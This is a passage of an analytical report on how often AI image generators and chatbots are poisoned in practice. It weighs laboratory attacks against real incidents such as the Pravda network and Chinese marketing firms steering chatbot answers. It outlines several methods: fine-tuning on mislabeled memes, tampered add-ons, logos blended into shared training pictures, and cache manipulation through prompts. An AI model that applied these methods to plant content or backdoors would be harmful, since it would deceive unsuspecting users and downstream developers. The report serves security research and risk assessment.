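PoisonGPT shows that someone could put a tampered model where strangers might download it, and that a standard test would probably miss the change. It isn't evidence that anyone malicious had done so. ATLAS correctly classifies it as an exercise, but a MITRE news item lists it among case studies drawn from "incidents" in 2023, and the AI Incident Database also includes it. A reader who counts entries without opening them could easily conclude that real attackers often poison models.

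### Manipulating what chatbots read

The Pravda network is the best-documented real campaign to influence AI systems through their data. It publishes pro-Russian falsehoods on websites that look like news outlets. Hershkovitz reports that the network has more than 180 sites and that over 1,900 links to them have appeared in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. About four-fifths of those links were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions. Some of the accompanying edits described the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an "internal conflict".

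According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 968*, which collects 27 reports on the Pravda network, the company NewsGuard asked 10 major chatbots about the network's false stories and found that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. The share of answers containing Pravda's claims would be far lower for ordinary questions.

It isn't clear that the network has corrupted any model's training. Hershkovitz writes that it "successfully poisons AI training data", and the database's summary also refers to training data. But NewsGuard's report refers to the "retrieved data" of chatbots, meaning pages that a chatbot looks up while answering. The chatbots also cited Pravda's sites as sources, which suggests that they found them through a search. Some of the propaganda has very likely entered training sets as well, since developers train on Wikipedia and much of the web. To find out whether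 it changed the models, someone would have to ask the same questions with search switched off, and Hershkovitz cites no such test.

Live search is much easier to manipulate than training, as a technology journalist showed in February 2026. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the journalist's account of spending 20 minutes on a false article that ranked the journalist first among tech reporters at eating hot dogs. In less than 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not present it as true. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, the chatbots must have found the article through live search, because a day is far too short to train and release a new model.

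OECD's *AI Chatbots Manipulated to Spread Misinformation via Simple Online Tricks* (2026) is dated six days before Schneier's post. It is probably about the same stunt, although it credits "researchers" and says the weakness has led to real harm.

Other people manipulate AI systems for money. In China, marketing firms plant articles online so that chatbots will recommend their clients' products, including some that are poor and some that don't exist. The practice is called generative engine optimization, after the older trade of pushing websites up in search results. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026) describes a paid industry around it. According to the entry, the firms both poison training data and manipulate AI search results. Live search is probably the main route, because a client who pays for publicity won't want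 to wait for the next model.

A separate OECD entry, *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*, alleges a covert trade in planting false data and hidden behavior in large models, involving foreign interference. Its AI-written summary doesn't name an attacker or an affected model, so the claim remains unproven.

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature falsely reported that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) traces the story to the Reddit group r/poisonai, whose members had posted fake news reports. The entry does not specify whether the reports reached the system through training or through search, but search is more likely for a news story in a search product.

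The members of r/poisonai most resemble the trolls and activists who might poison an image generator, since they apparently wanted to embarrass an AI company and had nothing to sell. They chose an absurd story over a disturbing one, and they could see the result by typing a question. The Pravda network wants to persuade people and the Chinese marketing firms want to sell products, so they have even less reason to shock people.

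### Asking the people who build models

Incident databases mostly contain incidents that the press has reported. People who build AI systems might know of attacks that never became public, but surveys of them provide little information about how often poisoning happens.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals in security and machine learning, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Eight had worked with neural networks, the type of model behind image generators and chatbots. Only one had worked with generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, yet four thought that such networks had security weaknesses. These answers measure worry rather than real incidents, and the sample is so small that they are weak evidence even of worry.

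Larger studies have asked mostly about awareness. Kakkad and colleagues cite interviews with 28 organizations, published in 2020, in which most engineers lacked the skills to secure their models. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reports that almost two-thirds of the 72 participants in a 2021 study rated security as important or very important, but that 24% had never heard of any of the common attacks on the researchers' list, which included poisoning. Someone who has never heard of poisoning is unlikely to report having seen it. Surveys could also produce false reports, because in another study that Kakkad and colleagues cite, people at small companies often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems.

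Appel also writes that attacks on machine-learning systems happen much more often than many practitioners realize. The claim covers all attacks, including attempts to steal models or fool them with odd inputs, and includes no figure for poisoning. Practitioners seem to worry about poisoning more than researchers would expect. In the studies Appel reviews, it was one of their two main concerns, while most research on attacks dealt with something else.

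Vectra AI reports in *Data poisoning* that none of the analyst or survey sources it checked gives a figure for how often poisoning occurs. This is fairly credible, since a high figure would help the company sell its security products. On the same page, the company says that the threat "is no longer theoretical", but one of its two examples is malware in a popular Hugging Face repository, which is a different kind of attack.

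### How a real case could leave no record

A company that finds poisoned pictures in its training data generally has no duty to tell the public. It can remove them, retrain the model and describe the change as an improvement. Adobe has not publicly explained the Pippi Longstocking pictures.

Some companies share information privately. MITRE's *threat informed defense to secure ai* (2024) describes a scheme in which trusted contributors exchange reports of AI incidents in protected and anonymized form. This encourages companies to be frank, but it also means that dozens of security teams could know about a real case that is missing from every public list.

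Poor documentation makes an attack harder to notice. In a 2022 study that Appel cites, fewer than half of the models had a model card, the description that people are supposed to publish alongside a model. Fewer than 20% of the cards had the section on risks and limitations filled in. A small company that downloads a poorly documented model may have no record of the model's training data, and so nothing to check when a customer complains.

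Even with full records, it is difficult to trace a picture back to the training data that caused it. *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a study by Zheng Dai and David Gifford of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in August. They developed a way to remove one part of a model's training data and regenerate a picture as though the model had never seen that part. In one example, they left out one artist at a time from a collection of public domain works by 744 artists. They found that when a model has learned from a large collection, no single piece of data makes much difference to the picture.

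Dai and Gifford's work applies mainly to copyright, and poisoned pictures may be easier to trace than ordinary ones. Poisoned pictures all push the model in the same direction, so removing all of them at once should change the result. Removing one at a time probably won't. If 100 poisoned pictures make a model draw a corpse for "a birthday cake", taking out any one of them leaves 99, and the model will probably still draw the corpse. Investigators would first have to guess what the pictures had in common to know which ones to remove together.

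Tracing should be easier for a model or add-on trained on a few dozen pictures, because each picture affects the result more. But when a stranger uploads a tampered add-on to a sharing site, the site receives only the weights, not the training pictures.

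## Why an attack that is easy in the laboratory may be rare outside it

With only 20 pictures and control over the model's training, researchers made Stable Diffusion produce a hateful meme from the prompt "a photo of a cat". There is still no documented case of anyone doing this to real users. The table compares the laboratory attacks with the real incidents that come closest.

| Case | Attacker | Aim | Access | Method | Easier substitute | Disturbing pictures? |
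|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful memes | Researchers | Showing the risk | Full control of training | Fine-tuning on mislabeled memes | Posting the memes | Yes, in the laboratory |
| PoisonLoRA | Researchers | Showing the risk | Add-ons they made | Tampered weights | Ads, jailbreaks | Yes, for anyone with the password |
| Nightshade | Artists | Consent and payment | Their own pictures | Hidden changes to pixels | Lawsuits | No |
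| NullBulge | Ryan Kramer | Probably money | Victims' computers | Malware in an AI art tool | None needed | No |
| Tay | 4chan users | Amusement | A public chatbot | Mostly dictated phrases | None needed | No, offensive text |
| New York map | Unnamed vandal | Hatred, shock or both | A map anyone can edit | A false place name | None needed | No, an offensive label |
| Siri | Unknown vandals | Unknown | Wikipedia accounts, two of them hijacked | A swapped portrait | None needed | Yes, but not generated |
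| School app | None known | None known | None known | Probably an accident | Not applicable | Yes |
| ByteDance | Tian Keyu, an intern | Computing power (accounts differ) | Inside the company | Interference with training | Complaining to managers | No |

In the table, only researchers deliberately made an image generator produce disturbing pictures. The trolls and vandals who upset strangers chose systems that quickly repeat whatever someone types or uploads, so they had no model to train. Kramer and Tian had unusually good access, but a gruesome picture would have drawn attention to what they were doing. Artists have a method that would probably work with disturbing pictures, but they don't want to use it that way.

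There are four possible explanations, and more than one may be right. Few people may want the result, or those who want it may have easier ways to get it. Laboratory studies may also give the attacker access that real attackers lack. Or attacks may happen without anyone recognizing them.

### Do too few people want it?

People who get into AI systems mostly use their access for something other than producing disturbing pictures, as we would expect if such attacks were rare for lack of demand. Kramer stole files, and Tian apparently wanted processors. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for the security company VulnCheck, describes attackers who broke into LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications. They collected login credentials, installed programs that mine cryptocurrency and tried to reach other machines, and disturbing pictures would not have helped with any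 of this.

Many people clearly try to upset strangers through computer systems. Trolls have vandalised maps and encyclopedias, broken into online lessons and flooded social media with racist pictures from an image generator. This is evidence against a lack of demand, which should also make such attempts rare.

A lack of motive explains the rarity better if the motive is defined narrowly. Many people like to shock others, but probably few want to do it by corrupting a model, waiting months and then missing the victim's reaction. This slow method is unattractive mainly because quicker ones exist. A rare motive also explains a handful of attacks more easily than none, because a single hobbyist with a grudge could carry one out.

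### Cheaper ways to get the same result

If substitutes explain the gap, attackers should choose simple methods even when researchers have published cleverer ones. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). The gradient in the title shows which small changes to an input are most likely to make a model get it wrong, and many laboratory attacks depend on calculating it.

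The team searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved it. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The team looked closely at a small number of the others and found decades-old tricks.

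Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use the method that takes the least money and effort, and that researchers measure this badly because they ignore people's time. Their example is a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector in as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts but was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. A criminal who needs money soon might prefer the third-place team's approach. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defenses from leading security conferences. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

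This supports the substitute explanation only indirectly, because phishers try to get past a detector rather than corrupt its training, and they quickly find out whether they have succeeded. The team also admitted at the end of its conference talk that it could not yet prove its claim about attackers in general.

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley ask why most internet users escape harm each year despite taking poor precautions. They argue that an attack on a large population has to be profitable on average, and many attacks that sometimes work are not. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

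Unlike in the dog example, an attacker who has corrupted a model can reach another user at no extra cost. Most of the cost is in preparing the pictures and getting them into a model, and a criminal would still need a way to earn it back. Herley's later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, explains that turning access into money is often the hardest part of a crime. By one estimate it cites, a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million, and making a model produce disturbing pictures seems unlikely to earn even that much.

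But the same article limits its argument to people who want money. An attacker who only wants acknowledgment can stop after taking a few screenshots or defacing a web page. The argument therefore explains why criminals leave image generators alone better than why trolls do. Trolls face deterrents too, mainly the time required and boredom, but nobody has measured these in the same way.

Even when an attack is profitable, criminals use it on few of the possible targets. Tajalizadehkhoob (2014) reports in *Online Banking Fraud and Target Selection by Cybercriminals* that criminals had attacked only 175 of about 6,500 American financial institutions with an online presence, including 48 of the 50 largest. If poisoners behaved similarly, they would concentrate on the biggest image services and ignore most small apps. A little-known drawing app would then be at less risk, unless the attacker specifically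 wanted to reach children.

### Most published weaknesses go unused

Records of attacks are much better for software in general than for AI poisoning, and they show that attackers ignore most of the flaws researchers find. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites a study in which only 5% of published software flaws had ever shown signs of real use by attackers. In December 2024 the US government's list of exploited flaws had 1,228 entries, about 0.5% of the 260,000 flaws published by then. The list deliberately covers only flaws that have a remedy and matter to government systems or critical infrastructure.

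In Garrity's newer figures, VulnCheck found the first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in those six months, down from 1.9% a year earlier (*The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026). Some of the 495 are older flaws, so 1.4% isn't exactly the share of new flaws that attackers used. The ratio fell because people published many more flaws, while the number that attackers used rose by 10% from the previous half-year.

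These figures are good evidence that a working attack in a paper doesn't imply one in the world, but they don't give the odds that someone will poison an image generator. A published flaw is usually one mistake in one product, which the maker can often fix before anyone uses it, whereas poisoning is a class of methods that no single update removes. A fairer comparison would be with other classes of attack, such as stolen passwords or fake downloads, which criminals use all the time.

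### Does the laboratory give attackers too much?

The attacker in Wu and colleagues' study controls all of the fine-tuning. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) examines how often companies give outsiders access close to what such studies assume. Of the 271 people surveyed who work with AI in industry, 71.6% said that outsiders could not access their training data, and only 6.6% said that the data was open to the public.

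Research and practice also differ greatly in how much training data an attacker can alter. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier review, the attacker alters between 10% and 30% of the training data. In the other three, the attacker alters an even larger share. Companies in the survey tended to take either a large share of their data from public sources or none. An outsider could not normally change a fifth of such a company's training data.

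This applies only partly to image generators. The people surveyed worked in areas such as healthcare, cybersecurity and the car industry, and many of their companies train on private records. Developers of large image models often collect pictures from the web, so an outsider can get material into the data much more easily, but can't easily supply enough of it. A company's data can also look better protected than it is. Among people who said that outsiders could not reach their training data, 10% took more than three-quarters of it from public sources, where somebody could have altered it before it was collected.

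The survey supports one assumption behind the hateful meme attack. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) said they fine-tune models from other organizations, so many companies could receive a model that has already been corrupted. Grosse and colleagues point out that the attacker then doesn't need to touch the company's data. But the figure includes models from well-known suppliers, and it doesn't show how many companies would accept one from a stranger.

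Poor access probably explains much of the lack of known attacks on the large commercial services, but it explains very little where strangers already trade files, because access there is easy. Anyone can upload an add-on to a sharing site, and $60 spent on lapsed domains would once have bought control of 40,000 pictures in a public collection. Yet there is no documented case of a poisoned add-on producing disturbing pictures, and the one direct search for tampering through lapsed domains found none.

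A newer attack shows that even a customer of an image service might have enough access. A service can save computing time by storing half-finished pictures and reusing them when someone else types a similar prompt. Sun, Jie and Liu (2025), in *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, rebuilt a system of this kind designed at Adobe and attacked it by typing prompts, as any customer could. They worked out what other people had asked for, then stored similar pictures that included a logo. When they replayed a million real prompts through one model, the system reused one of these pictures for 3,646 of them, and 2,104 of the results visibly contained a logo.

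The user gets something unrequested from an innocent prompt, but this isn't poisoning in the strict sense because nobody changed the training data or the weights. Sun and colleagues used their own test system, so the result doesn't show that any public service is vulnerable. The attacker also needed a median of 4,385 test prompts to recover each stored prompt, which a service watching for odd behavior could notice. Still, the attack avoids two obstacles that usually deter trolls, since it requires no influence over training and no wait for a new model. The researchers planted logos and suggested advertising as the purpose, but they didn't test disturbing pictures.

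### Attacks that nobody recognizes

The remaining possibility is that people do poison image generators and go undetected. We would then expect to see unexplained failures, companies fixing problems without giving a cause, and occasionally a poisoning discovered long afterward. The first two do happen, and the school app that drew women in lingerie is an example of both, but accidents would produce them too, so they are weak evidence of poisoning. A late discovery would be much stronger evidence, but none is on record for an image generator.

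Grosse and colleagues mention that their earlier research found cases of poisoning in practice. The public databases therefore probably miss some poisoning of AI systems, though nothing indicates that the cases they found involved image generators. Appel adds that even practitioners who know the risks struggle to judge how secure their own models are.

Attacks on software are also hard to detect, even with far better equipment. VulnCheck runs real, deliberately vulnerable computers on the internet to see who attacks them, and 79 sources were each the first to report at least one of the flaws that attackers began using in early 2026. Even so, Garrity warns that evidence of attacks often appears months or years after a flaw becomes public. Mell and Spring, who tried to estimate how many flaws the official lists miss, write that "we cannot measure what we cannot see". Image models seem to have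 no comparable network of test systems, so the record of attacks on them is presumably less complete.

### How much silence is worth

An attack is recorded only if somebody notices the pictures, works out that a person caused them, and makes this public. If the chances of these steps were 50%, 40% and 50%, only 10% of attacks would be recorded.

Suppose that five attacks have happened. If each has a 10% chance of being recognized, the chance that all five stay hidden is 0.9^5, or about 59%. If each has an 80% chance, the chance that all five stay hidden falls to 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. These invented numbers illustrate why a lack of known attacks is good evidence that attacks are rare only if people would probably recognize one.

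If someone starts out thinking that "no attacks" and "five attacks" are equally likely, hearing of none should raise their estimate of the chance of "no attacks" from 50% to 63% in the first case and to 99.97% in the second.

A lack of reported attacks is better evidence that attacks are uncommon than that none have happened. If there were 50 attacks, each with a 10% chance of being recognized, the chance that all would go unrecognized is only about 0.5%. This assumes that the chances are independent, which is generous. If nobody investigates bad add-ons on sharing sites, 50 poisoned ones could go as unnoticed as five.

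Whether an attack is recognized also depends on who the attacker is. Trolls like to boast and activists like to explain themselves, so either might well reveal what they had done. They are also among the people most likely to want a horrible picture to appear. The lack of a known case is therefore fairly good evidence that they haven't had a notable success, although they may have tried and failed. It is much weaker evidence about a secretive insider, or about someone who poisons an obscure add-on and tells nobody.

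### Shock or stealth

An attack that produces disturbing pictures is easy to notice. Someone who asks for a birthday cake and gets a corpse knows at once that something is wrong, even without knowing the cause, whereas a small logo on the cake box may not bother anybody. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in 20 people complain about the corpse and one in 10,000 about the logo. If the model makes 1,000 of either picture a day, the first complaint will arrive after about half an hour on average for the corpse and about ten days for the logo.

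Jang, Choi and colleagues, in *Silent Branding Attack*, a paper from the 2025 CVPR computer vision conference, show how inconspicuously a logo can be planted in an image generator. They noticed that a model will learn a pattern that recurs in its training pictures, even if no caption mentions it. After they fine-tuned a model on pictures that all included the same toy, the toy appeared in a "cozy campfire scene" even though the prompt hadn't asked for it.

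They then built a program that blends a logo into existing pictures. It finds a spot where a logo would look natural, such as a backpack or a shirt, and adapts the logo to the picture's style. In the team's scenario, a company's marketers share the altered collection online, and somebody else downloads it to improve their own model. People who checked a mixture of altered and original pictures rarely noticed the logos, though they easily spotted ones the team had pasted on at random.

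The table shows how often the logo appeared in pictures from models trained on two such collections. The prompts didn't mention it.

| Share of training pictures with the logo | General high-quality pictures | Tarot card style |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

The lowest of these shares is within the 10% to 30% that most poisoning papers assume, and the other two are well above it. Shares this large are possible here because the attacker supplies the entire collection, but someone trying to influence a large scrape of the web would have no hope of reaching them. Tying the logo to one kind of object takes a much smaller share. When altered pictures of backpacks made up 5% of the training set, the logo appeared in 48.5% of results for backpacks.

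The logo can also spread without the attacker. Jang and colleagues trained a second model on pictures made by the first, and the second model also drew the logo. In one trial the rate fell only from 51% to 43%. This could happen in practice because people share pictures they like, and others train on them.

Anyone who goes to the trouble of poisoning a model is more likely to want to advertise than to shock, because each extra picture with a logo has some value to the advertiser, whereas a disturbing picture has most of its effect the first time it makes the news. Marketing firms in China already plant articles to influence what chatbots recommend, so there is commercial interest in manipulating AI output. There is no documented case of a planted logo in an image generator either, but this is weaker evidence of rarity than the lack of cases involving disturbing pictures, because people would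 overlook a logo more easily than a corpse.

Jang and colleagues warn that the same method could embed hate symbols or offensive material, though they didn't test this. A hate symbol hidden in a wallpaper pattern might last as long as a logo, but few people would see it. If the attacker made it large enough to hurt people, somebody would soon report it. The exception might be a symbol that the targeted group recognizes and the company doesn't, as with the cartoon frog that Stable Diffusion's safety checker passes as harmless.

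Attackers who need an attack to last have little use for disturbing pictures. Those who want a scandal can accept quick exposure, because one horrible picture in a newspaper may be all they need, even if the company fixes the model that evening. But they seldom need to poison the model, since they can also use a jailbreak, a faked screenshot or one of the model's genuine failures.

### The case for worrying more

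These obstacles may not keep such attacks rare, because most of them concern effort, and AI is reducing that effort. To tamper with an add-on today, a person has to collect or make the pictures, write the captions, run the training and check that the result looks normal. None of this is very difficult, but it would take a beginner several evenings and a lot of patience. An AI agent, a system that carries out a long task with little supervision, could do much of the work for someone with no technical knowledge.

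Agents might help even more with the long wait that puts trolls off. An agent could test new models every day and report back only when one produced something the troll would laugh at. It could also maintain dozens of attempts at once, so a low chance of success for each would matter less.

The evidence so far on AI and attackers is mixed, and it comes from ordinary software. CIO Dive reports that the number of published programs for exploiting software flaws rose by 16.5% in 2025. AI wrote much of the additional code, and a lot of that code didn't work. Garrity reports that by the middle of 2026, attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people found with AI help. That is 1.3%, about the usual rate. But these numbers are a poor guide to what a malicious person could do with the agents available at the end of 2026, because they reflect older models and because many of the people who look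 for flaws with AI are trying to fix them.

Agents make poisoning easier, but they also make the substitutes easier, so attackers won't necessarily choose poisoning more often. An agent can fake a screenshot, search a model for bad results or write a convincing fake download page. If every method becomes ten times easier, an attacker still has the same reason to pick the easiest. Agents would change the choice mainly for people who specifically want a stranger to receive the picture from an innocent prompt, since no substitute does quite that. Agents also can't make a careful company accept a model from an unknown uploader.

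Better security elsewhere could also push attackers toward AI models. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris mostly argue that companies worry too much about attacks on models, but they expect such attacks to eventually become the easiest way in if companies improve only their conventional defenses.

### The case that the threat is overstated

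Raff and colleagues treat risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by the harm it would cause. For the average company, they put the probability of poisoning close to zero, however much the attacker knows about the model. They call poisoning "unrealistic" for attackers with little or partial knowledge, meaning unlikely unless the company is negligent. For attackers with full knowledge they call it "impractical", because anyone with that much access could do damage more easily in another way. For example, somebody who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to fool a diagnostic model could simply change the patient's record.

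They also searched MITRE's catalog and several well-known papers for realistic attacks. They kept eight cases, and none was a poisoning attack by someone with little or partial knowledge of the model, although they had looked for one. They advise companies to check where data comes from, keep earlier versions and go back to one if something goes wrong, none of which requires a special way of training the model.

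The argument has two weaknesses. The probabilities in the paper come from the researchers' own judgment, so they aren't separate evidence that poisoning is rare. The team also left out cases that relied only on human effort, including Tay, because it was interested in attacks that use machine learning techniques. That makes sense for its purpose, but when the question is who would produce disturbing pictures, it excludes the people who have shown the most interest in upsetting strangers.

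Despite those weaknesses, the skeptical case is strong for a company that trains its own model and knows where its data came from. Raff and colleagues make an exception for businesses whose models other people build on, because an attacker who corrupts one of these models can reach everyone downstream. People build this way on popular open-weight models and add-ons, and on models that a contractor fine-tunes for somebody else's app.
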